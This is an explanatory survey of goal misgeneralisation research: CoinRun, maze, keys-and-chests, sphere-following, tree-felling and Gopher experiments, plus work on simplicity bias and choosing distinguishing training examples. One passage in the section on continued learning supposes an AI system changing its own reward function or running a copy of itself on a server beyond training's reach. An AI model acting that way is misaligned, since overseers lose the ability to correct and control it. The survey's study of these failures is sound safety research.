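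The agents played adapted games from Procgen, a benchmark that generates many varied levels. Each agent saw only the screen pixels and typically trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps. The researchers then observed its behavior in levels where they had changed one thing.

### CoinRun

In CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin, which is the only source of reward. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game to test how well agents cope with new levels. The original version always puts the coin at the far right, so reaching the end of the level was already a proxy for collecting the coin, and Koch and colleagues did not have to add one. They trained an agent on the ordinary game, then put the coin in random places that the agent could still reach.

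The agent still went to the right-hand end. It avoided obstacles as well as before and sometimes ran into the coin by accident, but it often went straight past it. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment and published videos in which the agent reaches the end without the coin and earns nothing before time runs out.

An agent can often get the coin without aiming for it, so its score can hide that it learned the wrong goal. When Armstrong and colleagues retrained the standard agent, it got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. They also tried a crude player that chose at random between moving right, jumping right, and moving down and right, and it got the coin 55.50% of the time. A level is mostly a path from left to right, so anything that travels along it will hit the coin more often than not. They attribute the other 3.63 percentage points to the trained agent's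 skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. In one of their levels, the agent jumps up and down against the right-hand wall indefinitely, with the coin visible on the ground behind it.

In a neater check, Shah and colleagues made the coin invisible. Their agent's average reward over 1,000 episodes hardly changed. An agent looking for the coin should have done much worse.

### Does the CoinRun agent have a goal?

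These results show that the agent was not pursuing the coin, but they don't establish that it had some other goal. To judge whether a system has a goal, Koch and colleagues use a standard from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", by which a system has a goal if describing it as pursuing that goal helps to predict what it does. "Get to the end of the level" meets this standard fairly well, since it predicts the agent's route through unfamiliar levels.

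The 2022 version of the paper adds the formal comparison between agents and devices, but only for a much simpler world. The researchers wrote rules that generated paths across a grid of 20 by 20 squares. One set of paths led to where the goal used to be, and the other moved at random unless it came across a memorised route. The calculation gave a probability of 0.9999 that the first set came from an agent and about 0.07 that the second did. So the method can distinguish a wrong goal from incompetence in clean, constructed examples of each. The paper does not apply it to the CoinRun agent or to any other trained network.

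More direct evidence comes from the CoinRun network's critic, the part that estimates how much reward is still to come. Training uses these estimates to improve the actor, the part that chooses actions. Koch and colleagues compared the critic's estimates for 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference.

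The researchers then made the end wall permeable. The critic had learned to value the wall, and its estimate was highest just before the wall. If the actor had learned the same proxy, it should have stopped there or come back. Instead, the actor passed through all 114 times it reached the wall and kept going right, so it had learned something like "move right".

This experiment confirms that the coin played no part, but it also weakens the case for calling the proxy a goal. "Move right" comes close to describing the movements themselves, and a network could follow the rule "go right and jump over anything dangerous" without aiming at any outcome. This matters little to a teacher who wanted the agent to get the coin, because she can predict the failure equally well either way. But it makes CoinRun poor evidence about agents that plan how to achieve an outcome.

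### The cheese maze

The maze experiment provides better evidence of something goal-like inside a network, although the agent turns out to be less single-minded than the first report suggested. Koch and colleagues trained an agent on randomly generated mazes with a piece of cheese always in the upper right corner. When they put the cheese in random places, they report, the agent ignored it and went to the corner. (In another version, which set colour against shape, the agent went by colour.)

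In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined one of these maze networks more closely. During training, the cheese had been somewhere in the five-by-five squares in the top right corner. They collected about 5,000 mazes with a junction where the agent had to choose between the route to the cheese and the route to the corner. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. In most of the others it went to the corner, and occasionally to neither.

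From three distances, all involving the cheese, the researchers could predict with 82.4% accuracy whether the agent would reach it, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would. The straight-line distance from the junction to the cheese mattered even after they allowed for the number of steps the agent would have to walk. Seeing cheese nearby seems to make the agent go for it, even if a wall makes the route long. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has several goals and that the situation determines which one it pursues.

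They also found part of the mechanism. About halfway through the network are 128 channels, each a grid of numbers that roughly corresponds to a map of the maze. In eleven of them, high values mark the position of the cheese. The researchers tested whether these channels affect behaviour by replacing their values with values from another maze. The agent's most likely move at the junction changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. Raising one of the 32,768 numbers at this stage of the network often sent the agent towards the matching spot in the maze, even though there was no cheese there. This gave only partial control over the agent, and it worked less well for places far from the route to the top right corner.

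So this agent had learned both to track the cheese and to head for the corner. Both had earned reward in training, and nothing had forced it to give one up. Definitions of goal misgeneralisation based on a single wrong reward function $R'$ describe such an agent badly, because it pursues the intended goal in some mazes and the proxy in others.

A similar failure can occur when the proxy is imperfect in training. In 2025, Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that standard training still led to goal misgeneralisation in simple grid mazes, and they proved a result that explains how a few exceptions can fail to prevent it. Training rarely finds the very best policy, so they assume only that it finds one whose average score is within some margin $\varepsilon$ of the best. Suppose that scores run from 0 to 1 and that the cheese is away from the corner in a fraction $\alpha$ of the training mazes. An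 agent that always goes to the corner loses at most $\alpha$ on average. If

$$\alpha \le \varepsilon,$$

training may settle for that agent. With a margin of 1%, for example, it could do so even if one maze in 200 had its cheese elsewhere. The theorem shows that this outcome is possible, but not how likely it is.

### Keys and chests

In the next experiment, the proxy is a step towards the reward. In keys and chests, a task Matthew Barnett suggested in 2019, the agent collects keys in a maze and uses up one for each chest it opens. Only opening chests earns reward. Koch and colleagues trained the agent in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, then tested it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests.

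Each key opens one chest, so the agent needs every key when there are three keys and six chests. When there are six keys and three chests, three of the keys are useless, and fetching them only delays the reward. The trained agent still routinely went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys it already held, which the game displays in the top right corner of the screen. The researchers describe its goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They suggest that it may have learned this goal because collecting keys is a less sparse objective than opening chests, meaning that an agent achieves it more often.

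The episodes in which the agent gets stuck beneath its own inventory look more like capability failures, because the agent isn't pursuing any goal competently. The average reward was also much lower in the test mazes than in training, but this is hard to interpret because changing the numbers of keys and chests can change how much reward is available. The best evidence here is the agent's detours for useless keys, which show how an agent can come to treat a means as an end when the means was scarce throughout its training.

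### The agent that followed the wrong leader

Koch and colleagues set out to produce these failures, but Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022) say in *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* that they did not design the behaviour of the agent that visits coloured spheres. They say it came out of earlier work on cultural transmission, in which agents learn by watching others.

The correct order changes from episode to episode. In training, a scripted bot serves as the expert. It is present only some of the time and may vanish at a random point, so the agent does best if it follows the bot and remembers the order. Following the bot earns no reward in itself, but the designers also trained the network to predict the bot's relative position, which probably made the agent more likely to attend to it.

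For the test, Shah and colleagues kept the partner present throughout and tried bots that behaved differently, including the anti-expert that led the agent to its large negative score. The agent kept following the anti-expert even after being penalized at the first wrong sphere. It could detect each penalty because its past rewards were among its inputs, and it should have responded to the first one by exploring for itself. But its partner had never been wrong in training, so it had no chance to learn to stop following after a penalty.

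This result is stronger evidence than CoinRun in two respects. Nobody arranged the training to produce the failure, and the agent had information that could have corrected it. But the change at test was extreme, because a partner that always chooses a wrong sphere is about as misleading as possible.

### Shields and trees

Shah and colleagues built two grid worlds to show that the situation can change without anyone intervening. In the first, it changes only because the agent runs for longer. A 14-by-14 grid starts with five apples, five shields and five monsters. The agent gains a point for each apple and loses one for each collision with a monster. If it is carrying a shield, it loses no points, and the collision destroys both the shield and the monster. The best policy is to collect shields while monsters remain and apples once the monsters are gone.

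One agent trained on 25-step episodes, during which there were almost always monsters left. In 200-step test episodes, trained agents often destroyed all the monsters, which made shields useless. The agent trained on 25-step episodes kept collecting shields and got fewer apples than an agent trained on 200-step episodes. It did not collect only shields, and the researchers place its goal somewhere between "always prefer shields" and the intended one. An agent trained on 100-step episodes had encountered times without monsters during training, and it behaved almost exactly like the agent trained on 200-step episodes.

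The rewards in the 25-step episodes were enough to tell the two goals apart. The agent sometimes ate an apple and earned a point, and it never earned anything for picking up a shield. But an agent that always preferred shields still scored well enough in those episodes that training did not remove the preference.

In the second world, the agent changes the situation through its own success. A smaller grid starts with ten trees, and each tree the agent fells earns one point. If $n$ trees are left, the chance of a new one appearing is

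$$r(n) = \max\!\left(10^{-6},\; 0.3 \times \frac{\log(1+n)}{\log 11}\right).$$

With nine trees standing, the chance of a new tree appearing at each step is about 0.29, or one new tree every three or four steps. With one tree, the chance is about 0.09. With none, it is one in a million, so an agent that cuts down the last tree can expect to wait a million steps for another. The best policy is to leave enough trees standing to keep the rate high.

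This agent never stops learning, and nobody resets its world. At first it moved at random and rarely cut down a tree, so getting better at cutting them down always increased its reward. Once it was good enough, it cut down every tree in most copies of the world and then got almost no reward for a long time. Eventually it learned to leave the trees alone when six or fewer remained, and both the trees and its reward recovered.

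Shah and colleagues interpret the middle period as pursuit of the goal "chop trees as fast as possible". One could equally say that the agent had no wrong goal and had only not yet learned that trees run out. They define a goal only by behaviour, so their definition cannot distinguish between these descriptions. The example more convincingly shows that an agent's growing skill can take it outside the situations it learned from.

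### Gopher's needless questions

The last of these cases involves no reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, an early large language model from DeepMind with 280 billion parameters, a prompt describing a computer system that evaluates expressions such as $x + y - 3$. The system was supposed to ask for the values of any unknown variables, then give the answer. Ten example dialogues followed, each with exactly two unknowns. The researchers then tested Gopher on expressions with zero to three unknowns, with 100 randomly generated prompts for each number.

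Gopher asked the right number of questions when there were one or three unknowns, but it still asked a question when there were no unknowns. Given $6 + 2$, it asked what 6 was and answered 8 only after the user replied "6". All ten examples fitted both "ask for what you need" and "ask at least one question before you answer", and Gopher's behaviour matched the second rule.

Unlike the game-playing agents, Gopher was also given the intended goal in words, since the prompt told it when to give the answer. The examples seem to have outweighed that instruction. The case shows that ten examples can mislead a learner in the same way as 100,000 game levels. But Gopher was not a very capable system, as it made mistakes in simple sums even when it asked the right questions, so the case is weak evidence about how later models treat instructions that conflict with examples.

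### Did the results need coaxing?

In *more examples of goal misgeneralization*, a post about the paper by Shah and colleagues, one of the paper's authors recalls that two of the examples were easy to find. The sphere-following agent failed without any coaxing. The Gopher experiment, which came from the idea that an AI might learn to value gathering information for its own sake, worked immediately. If researchers had needed to try hundreds of set-ups to find a handful of failures, the failures might be rare.

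The shield world needed a lot of adjustment. In one early version, the agent learned to run away from the monsters and ignored the shields, so the team made the monsters faster. In another, it moved almost at random, perhaps because apples and shields were so dense that there was little benefit in planning a route. The tree world was originally a never-ending version of the shield world, but the team could not find a learning algorithm that worked there. After a long time they removed the shields, and the simpler version soon showed the effect.

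Other attempts to get a model to competently pursue a wrong goal failed altogether. For instance, the team guessed that a language model that summarised news articles might learn that stating real-world facts is important, and would invent some when summarising essays that had none. It did sometimes make up facts, but its behaviour looked generally strange rather than like competent pursuit of that goal.

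Much of the adjustment went into making the agents competent, which any demonstration of goal misgeneralisation requires. Making the monsters faster instead strengthened the proxy, because it made shields more valuable in training. The standard CoinRun game already contained the proxy, but the maze and the keys and chests needed specially arranged training levels. The experiments show that the failure happens with ordinary training methods and correct rewards. They provide very little evidence of how often it happens, and Shah and colleagues acknowledge that many of their examples were designed to show it. They call for more systematic work, such as varying the features that stay fixed in training and estimating what fraction of them cause a wrong goal to appear.

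### Would continued learning correct the goal?

Another objection is that most of these tests were unfair because the researchers stopped training the agent before they changed its world, which gave it no chance to adapt. An agent that kept learning would usually correct itself. Suppose the yellow-ball robot continues to train in the room with the yellow cube. Each time it fetches the cube, it gets no reward and becomes slightly less likely to fetch it again. After enough attempts, it goes to the ball. More generally, an agent tends to do whatever it wrongly values, and doing so produces the feedback that corrects the mistake.

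This argument is right about many cases, and the tree-felling agent did recover this way. *More examples of goal misgeneralization* replies that continual learning makes little difference, because everything an agent has experienced so far can be treated as training and whatever it does next as a test. That is true, but it shows only that the agent can still make the first mistake. A teacher can tolerate that mistake if it is a cube on the floor instead of a ball.

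Two kinds of action can prevent further training from correcting an agent. The first is an action that cannot be undone. When Shah and colleagues set the minimum rate of regrowth to zero, the agent cut down the last tree before it had learned to spare any, and it never recovered because it had nothing left to learn from. The second is an action that stops the correction. An AI system could change its own reward function, or run a copy of itself on a server where training does not reach it.

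The other exception is a situation that the agent avoids, because it gets feedback only on what it tries. Suppose the shaded corners of the robot's training rooms were always empty, and it learned to stay out of them. If the ball in a new room is in a shaded corner, the robot never goes there, so it never earns the reward or gets evidence that its rule is wrong. Making it try random actions now and then would probably solve the problem in a room full of toys. That remedy is worse where a random action could do serious damage, so the mistaken avoidance may last there.

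Even outside these exceptions, someone has to keep supplying correct rewards after the agent is deployed. If the teacher stops scoring the robot once it seems to have learned its task, the robot can no longer correct itself.

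## Which feature a learner picks up, and how to find out

When several rules fit the training examples equally well, the learner's inductive bias determines which one it learns. A teacher who could predict that bias would know before training that her robot would learn "yellow" instead of "yellow ball". Researchers have found that learners tend to pick up whichever feature is easiest to detect, and that features learned early tend to keep their influence. But it is hard to predict which feature will be easiest for a given network. Researchers who trained similar agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes reached opposite conclusions about whether colour or shape matters more. It is safer to train the agent and test what it has learned than to rely on a prediction.

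### What makes a feature easy to learn

The cleanest evidence comes from image classifiers, which only have to label pictures. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) trained networks on simple pictures in which colour, shape, size and orientation all predicted the label perfectly. They then tested which feature the networks used by showing them pictures that mixed features from different classes, such as the colour of one and the shape of another. Networks of three designs, each trained from ten random starting points, nearly always used colour. When the researchers removed colour as a clue, the networks used size. In photographs of faces, where ethnicity, gender and age were equally good clues, the networks favoured ethnicity, though less strongly.

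This is an example of simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn simple rules before complicated ones. Researchers disagree about what "simple" means. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) lists several definitions. For instance, a rule might be simple if it has a short description, if a small network can learn it, or if it depends on only a few dimensions of the input. Paren expects these definitions to agree in most practical cases.

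A network's behaviour depends on the values of its parameters, often millions of them. Scimeca and colleagues explain the preference for colour by arguing that far more combinations of these values produce a simple rule than a complicated one, so training is more likely to end at a simple rule. The forum post *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) applies the same idea to goals, conjecturing that the CoinRun agent learned "go to the end of the level" because that goal constrains fewer parameters than "pick up the coin and go to the end". A commenter replied that the order in which a network learns things may matter more than how many combinations of values produce each rule.

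Both factors seem to matter. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, 2024) trained networks to report an easy feature and a hard one at the same time. The networks got both right, but the easy feature accounted for much more of the variation in their internal activity. Teaching the hard feature first narrowed the gap without closing it. This is only indirect evidence about goals, because these networks had to learn both features, whereas an agent in an ambiguous environment needs only one.

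How easily a feature can be read from an untrained network can hint at whether the network will learn it. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, tried to read the colour, shape and texture of objects from the activity of networks with random parameters. Colour was easiest to read, then shape, then texture. They then trained the networks on pictures in which two of the features predicted the label equally well. The networks mainly represented colour when the pair was colour and shape, and shape when the pair was shape and texture. In parts of the network, the other feature became harder to read than it had been before training.

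A network can rely on an easy feature even when it is the less reliable clue. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's *predictivity* (how often it gives the right label) from its *availability* (how easily a network can extract it). In one experiment, each picture contained a circle and a square, and the colour of each gave a clue to the label. The square's colour was right 90% of the time. When the circle was sufficiently larger than the square, the network relied too much on the circle's colour, even if it was the less reliable clue. So a teacher who trains with large yellow objects may make colour more available without realising it.

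More data can overcome this preference, but only if the easy feature sometimes gives the wrong answer. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, model a network as choosing the rule $p$ that minimises

$$L(p) + N \cdot D(p),$$

where $L(p)$ is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, $N$ is the number of examples, and $D(p)$ is the average cost per example, in bits, of the rule's imperfect predictions. The intended rule beats a simpler proxy once

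$$N > \frac{L(\text{intended}) - L(\text{proxy})}{D(\text{proxy}) - D(\text{intended})}.$$

Suppose the intended rule takes 200 more bits to describe than the proxy but saves 0.05 bits per example. The learner switches to it after 4,000 examples. But if the proxy fits every example, as it did in the yellow-ball rooms, the learner never switches. Marty and colleagues tested the model on handwritten digits, with colour as a simple but unreliable clue to the label, and found that the networks changed the features they relied on much as the model predicted. They also found that, with enough data, a network can move on from the digit's shape to a more complicated clue that works only in the training environments.

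Simplicity bias also varies in strength between kinds of network. Paren compared transformers, the design behind most language models, with simpler networks called multilayer perceptrons. The transformers handled noisy labels better but had more trouble learning complicated features, even highly predictive ones. The comparison is rough, because the transformers had about 35 times as many parameters and Paren trained the two with different settings. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a feature one network learns easily will be easy for another to learn.

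### Offering the agent two objects

A tester can find out which feature a trained agent uses by offering it two objects that each share one feature with the training target, and counting how often it takes each. For the yellow-ball robot, these could be a yellow cube and a blue ball. If the robot usually goes to the cube, it relies more on colour than on shape. The tester has to vary the objects' positions, because otherwise a robot that goes to the nearest object could seem to prefer yellow.

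The test comes from child psychology. Quine's "gavagai" example prompted psychologists to ask how children work out what a new word refers to, and they found that children tend to apply a new name to objects of the same shape rather than the same colour. In *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Ritter, Barrett and colleagues gave a similar test to networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They showed a network an object, one item that matched its shape and another that matched its colour, and checked which item the network treated as more similar to the object. One network chose the shape match 68% of the time on photographs from a psychology laboratory and 97% of the time on photographs from the web.

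Ritter and colleagues then tested 15 networks that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training. The networks were almost equally accurate on ordinary photographs, but the strength of their preference for shape varied noticeably.

The method can compare only features the tester has thought of. It can show which of two features has more influence, but not whether the agent ignores the other.

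### A yellow line, a yellow gem and a red line

The experiment closest to the yellow ball began with a maze from Langosco and colleagues, who trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then let it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. The agent usually went to the gem, which suggested that it had learned to seek the colour instead of the shape.

*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) identifies a flaw in this test. The program shrinks each picture from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64 before the agent receives it. In the large mazes, this erased the line about half the time but the gem only about a fifth of the time. So in many tests, the agent could not have chosen the red line by its shape because it could not see the line.

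They built a simpler version with mazes of five by five squares, clearly visible objects and pure colours. There were no dead ends, so the agent could always reach one object without crossing the other. A training run took 40 minutes of processor time instead of 40 hours, which allowed them to train over 1,000 agents and test them in more than 10 million episodes.

They measured skill by the number of steps an agent took to reach an object. A trained agent needed about 4 steps on average, and a random one 96. They measured preference by how often the agent reached each object first. An agent heading for one object may step on the other by accident. When they made one object invisible, the agent still reached it first about 20% of the time, so they treated 80% as a full preference.

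The first 100 agents learned to reach a yellow line and differed only in their random seed. Most strongly preferred a yellow gem to a red line, which matched the original result, although several had no preference. But when the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many of the same agents preferred the line. These agents seemed to have learned colour when tested with the red line, but shape when tested with the green one.

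The explanation is that the agent receives each picture as three grids of numbers, called channels, for red, green and blue. Pure yellow is full red plus full green, with no blue. In training, the agent can therefore find a yellow line equally well by using the red channel, the green channel or both.

The green and red channels give different results in the test. In the green channel, a green line looks exactly like the yellow line from training, while the gem is visible but has the wrong shape. In the red channel, only the gem stands out. Agents that learned mainly through the green channel should therefore take the green line, and those that relied mainly on the red channel should take the gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek conclude that the agents' apparent choice between colour and shape comes largely from an arbitrary choice of channel. Shape still has a role in this explanation, because a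 yellow gem is as bright as a green line in the green channel, so an agent that uses this channel must have some other reason to prefer the line.

The background textures had also influenced the result, because they were not equally bright in all three channels. When the researchers trained 100 new agents on plain black backgrounds, the red line and the green line gave much more similar results. To test the channel explanation, they then had these agents choose between a red line and a green line. The agents split roughly evenly, and those that preferred the green line also tended to prefer the yellow gem to the red line. This relationship accounted for 56% of the variation between agents ($R^2 = 0.56$), so channels explain much of the variation but not all of it. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, as if it had learned both shape and colour.

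Another result remains unexplained. The researchers trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, so the target appeared only in the red channel. They expected these agents to choose a yellow line over a red gem, because a yellow line looks the same as a red one in that channel, but about half chose the gem.

To look for rare behaviour, they trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which is visible in all three channels, and tested each on 11 pairs of objects. Only one agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining fully skilful. Another did worse than a random agent when each of the two lines appeared in only one channel. Each preference was measured over 1,000 episodes, so a strong one is unlikely to be noise, although a few odd scores will occur by chance across so many agents and tests. A teacher who trained ten agents would probably never see such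 a case, and would get no warning of it from the training procedure.

### What agents keep from earlier training

Many systems are trained in several stages, each with its own goal. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studied how earlier goals affect later ones. Its agents moved through random mazes on an eight-by-eight grid to reach an object with a particular colour and shape. The three colours (red, blue and black) and four shapes (cross, diamond, plus and ring) made 12 possible targets. An agent gained 1 point for reaching the target and lost 0.1 for each step that did not reach it.

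They trained one agent on each target, then trained copies of each agent on every red or black target in a second stage. The main analysis used 108 agents, 12 with one stage of training and 96 with two. For a later part of the study, they added agents whose mazes also contained a worthless distractor object, which brought the total to 298.

Each agent then faced every possible pair of 24 objects, including some with a colour or shape that had never been a target. That made 276 pairs, with 100 episodes for each. Brown and Young asked whether a single score per object could summarise an agent's choices, as chess ratings summarise the strength of players. If object $A$ has score $V_A$ and object $B$ has score $V_B$, then the agent should choose $A$ over $B$ with probability

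$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(V_A - V_B)}}.$$

Equal scores give each object a 50% probability of being preferred, and a 2-point lead gives the higher-scoring object about 88%. Scores fitted to three quarters of an agent's pairs correctly predicted the preferred object in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties.

Nothing in training required this consistency, because the agents had never had to choose between two rewarding objects. The consistency means that an agent's behaviour with a few pairs reveals a lot about its behaviour with others. It does not show that the agent represents a goal or plans to achieve it, because an agent that merely responded to each feature with a certain strength, and went wherever the total was highest, would also have consistent scores.

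The scores showed three patterns. First, some features were more *salient* than others, meaning that agents learned to value them more strongly. Shapes usually had more influence than colours, although an agent trained on a red diamond valued red more than the diamond shape. The cross was the most salient feature, and black, also the colour of the walls, was the least.

Second, agents kept valuing features that were no longer rewarded. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds.

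Third, a feature that the agent already valued made it learn less about new ones. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross came to value red even more, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross did. Valuing red was already enough to lead it to the new target, so it learned less about the cross.

### How latent policy gradients predict preferences

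Brown and Young also tried to predict an agent's preferences from its training history alone. Their method, latent policy gradients, replaces the network's 4.8 million parameters with ten numbers and simulates how training would change those numbers.

1. Describe each object by a list $\phi$ of ten entries, one for each colour and shape. An entry is 1 if the object has that feature and 0 if not.

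2. Give the object a value $v = \phi \cdot S w$. Here $w$ holds the ten numbers that training changes, and $S$ is a table of fixed numbers, called the saliency matrix. It determines how quickly the agent comes to value each feature and how far training on one feature affects the value of another.

3. Turn values into choices. Reaching neither object has a value of 0, so the probability of reaching object $a$ in a maze that also contains $b$ is $e^{v_a}/(1 + e^{v_a} + e^{v_b})$.

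4. Simulate a stage of training by adjusting $w$ in 100 small steps. If the maze contains only the target, each step changes $w$ in proportion to
$$(1 - \tau v)\,\sigma(v)\,\big(1 - \sigma(v)\big)\,S^{T}\phi,$$
where $v$ is the target's value, $\phi$ its features and $\sigma(v) = 1/(1+e^{-v})$. The steps raise the target's value until it approaches $1/\tau$, where they shrink to nothing.

5. Begin the next stage with the $w$ that the last one produced. This is how the method carries old values forward.

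6. Compare the predicted choices with those of the real agents, and adjust $S$, $\tau$ and the starting value of $w$ to reduce the difference. These amount to 57 numbers, which are the same for every agent.

A small calculation shows why the method reproduces persistence and blocking. It uses the fitted values of $S$ and $\tau$ but, for simplicity, starts $w$ at zero and runs each stage to the end. The fitted $\tau$ is 0.698, so each stage brings its target to $1/0.698 \approx 1.43$.

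| Training | Value of red | Value of diamond | Value of cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.47 | −0.05 | 0.97 |
| Red diamond only | 0.80 | 0.63 | −0.20 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.07 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.03 | 0.40 | 0.82 |

After training on the red diamond, a red cross is already worth $0.80 - 0.20 = 0.60$. The second stage only adds the remaining 0.83, which it divides between red and cross. The cross ends up at 0.36 instead of 0.97, while the diamond keeps nearly all its value. In the opposite order, the cross ends up at 0.82. Brown and Young found the same effect in their real agents, which often valued the cross much less when it appeared in the second target than in the first, as long as the two targets shared a feature. They compare their method to a well-known model of conditioning in animals. An animal that has learned that a light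 predicts food learns little about a tone that later accompanies the light.

The method predicted the agents' choices fairly well. Its average error, which measures how far the predicted frequencies diverged from the real ones, was 0.151. Guessing that all three outcomes were equally likely gave an error of 0.368, and the lowest possible error for any method that adds up feature values was 0.125. So the method achieved about 89% of the possible improvement over guessing. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, it still predicted the choices of agents with two stages much better than guessing did, with an error of 0.185 compared with 0.378.

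The method's reported accuracy at identifying the object an agent preferred is 87.71% if episodes in which the agent reached neither object are included, and 79.03% if they are left out. The lower figure is probably fairer to compare with the 89.73% for preference scores, since those predictions also concern only which of two objects the agent chose. Even so, 79% is impressive for a method that uses only a description of each agent's training and 57 shared numbers.

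Accounting for the order of the training stages adds little to the method's accuracy. A version that treated both stages as simultaneous identified the preferred object 87.10% of the time, compared with 87.71% for the full method. A version that ignored the first stage got only 77.28%. Knowing everything these agents trained on is important for predicting them, but the order usually matters much less.

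### Why one experiment found colour and the other shape

Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents went mostly by color, choosing a yellow gem over a red line, while Brown and Young's agents usually relied more on shape. Much of this difference comes from the particular objects used in each experiment.

A yellow line is bright in two colour channels, red and green. A yellow gem is bright in both, while a red line is bright in only one, so the test between them favoured colour. Many of the agents switched preference when the line was green instead of red. Brown and Young's red, green and blue each use a single channel, so no two of them partly overlap as yellow and red do.

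Brown and Young's result is also an average over several colours and shapes. In their fitted model, the feature strengths are 8.9 for cross, 6.1 for both plus and ring, 4.8 for blue, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for diamond and 1.6 for black. If they had trained agents only on red and blue diamonds, they would probably have concluded that colour matters more than shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek used only one pair of shapes, a line and a gem, so we cannot tell how their agents would have responded to a cross.

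The experiments also differed in other ways, including network design, picture size and backgrounds. Nobody has changed these one at a time to find out how much each contributes.

The design of a network matters, but it does not settle whether the network goes by colour or shape. Brown and Young attribute their agents' preference for shape to the convolutional network they used, a common design for processing images. This would mean that convolutional networks favour shape by nature, which is doubtful. Brown and Young cite Ritter and colleagues' result as support, but those networks had learned from photographs labelled by type of object, for which shape is a useful clue, whereas Brown and Young's started from random parameters. Some of the networks that went by colour in the experiments of Scimeca and colleagues and of Hermann and Lampinen were also convolutional.

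All this limits how well anyone can predict an agent's goal in advance. Rules such as "networks prefer colour" are too crude, because the result depends on which colour, which shape and how the picture is fed to the network. Latent policy gradients predict it much better, but Brown and Young first had to measure the preferences of many agents with the same network in the same kind of maze. A teacher could do something similar with little compute by training a few agents on simplified versions of her task and testing them with pairs of objects.

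The teacher would still have to allow for chance. Brown and Young trained each agent with only one random seed. They argue that their many combinations of targets make up for this, which is reasonable for averages but less so for any single agent. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained their agents identically except for the seed, and some went to the green line while others went to the gem. If the teacher retrains her robot with a new seed, she has to test it again.

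## Choosing examples that separate the goal from its proxies

A teacher who cannot reliably predict which feature her robot will learn can narrow the possibilities by choosing training examples in which the intended goal and a proxy require different behaviour. These are *distinguishing examples*. One is a room with a yellow cube near the door and a yellow ball at the far end, because the robot would go to a different place if its goal were "pick up the yellow object" rather than "pick up the yellow ball". The teacher needs very few kinds of distinguishing example if she knows which attributes might matter, but finding the right ones is much harder if she doesn't.

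### Four questions for four attributes

In the strict version of the training rooms, every target was yellow, a ball, on the left and nearest to the robot. Suppose the learner knows that the goal requires one or more of these four attributes and nothing else, which leaves 15 possible rules. For each attribute, the learner can show the teacher an object that lacks only that attribute and ask whether it still counts as a target.

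| Object | What it lacks | Does it count? | What the learner can infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue ball, on the left, nearest | Yellow | No | The goal requires yellow |
| Yellow cube, on the left, nearest | Ball | No | The goal requires a ball |
| Yellow ball, on the right, nearest | Left | Yes | The side doesn't matter |
| Yellow ball, on the left, farther away | Nearest | Yes | The distance doesn't matter |

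Only "yellow ball" fits all four answers. Three yes-or-no questions would not always be enough, because three answers have only eight possible combinations and there are 15 rules to tell apart. In general, $k$ questions are enough for $k$ attributes, so ten questions can pick out one rule from 1,023. Each object has to lack exactly one attribute, because if the teacher rejected a blue cube, the learner could not tell whether the colour or the shape was wrong.

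The method relies on the goal being a simple combination. If the goal were "balls on the left and yellow things on the right", the learner would infer "ball" from the four answers, which is wrong for a blue ball on the right. A learner that assumed nothing about the rule would need 14 questions, one for each kind of object that training left out.

A robot that learns from rewards cannot ask questions about its goal, so the teacher has to design training rooms where the rewards answer them. A room with a yellow cube but no yellow ball would not teach the robot that the cube is the wrong object, because the robot would score zero whatever it did. The room also needs a yellow ball, so that the robot misses a reward if it fetches the cube.

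The same approach works for goals that weigh several things against each other. Shah and colleagues describe an assistant that learns to book flights from the past choices of a user, Alice, who strongly prefers non-stop flights and also dislikes night flights and high prices. In both training examples, she takes the only non-stop flight, which is a night flight. An assistant that believes she likes night flights and high prices predicts both choices correctly, then books the worst flight on the next list. Seeing her choose between two non-stop flights that differ only in price, and between two that differ only in time of day, would have corrected both mistakes. To learn how much more she would pay to avoid flying at night, the assistant would also need examples in which the night flight is cheaper.

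### The attribute nobody listed

These questions cover only the attributes somebody has thought of. Suppose everything in the training rooms was on the floor and the robot learned "yellow ball on the floor". If the teacher checks colour, shape, side and distance using only objects on the floor, the robot passes every check but still ignores a yellow ball on a low shelf.

CoinRun's levels vary in many ways, but the coin's position does not change. Langosco and colleagues point out that this kind of diversity did not prevent goal misgeneralisation, and that a different kind was needed.

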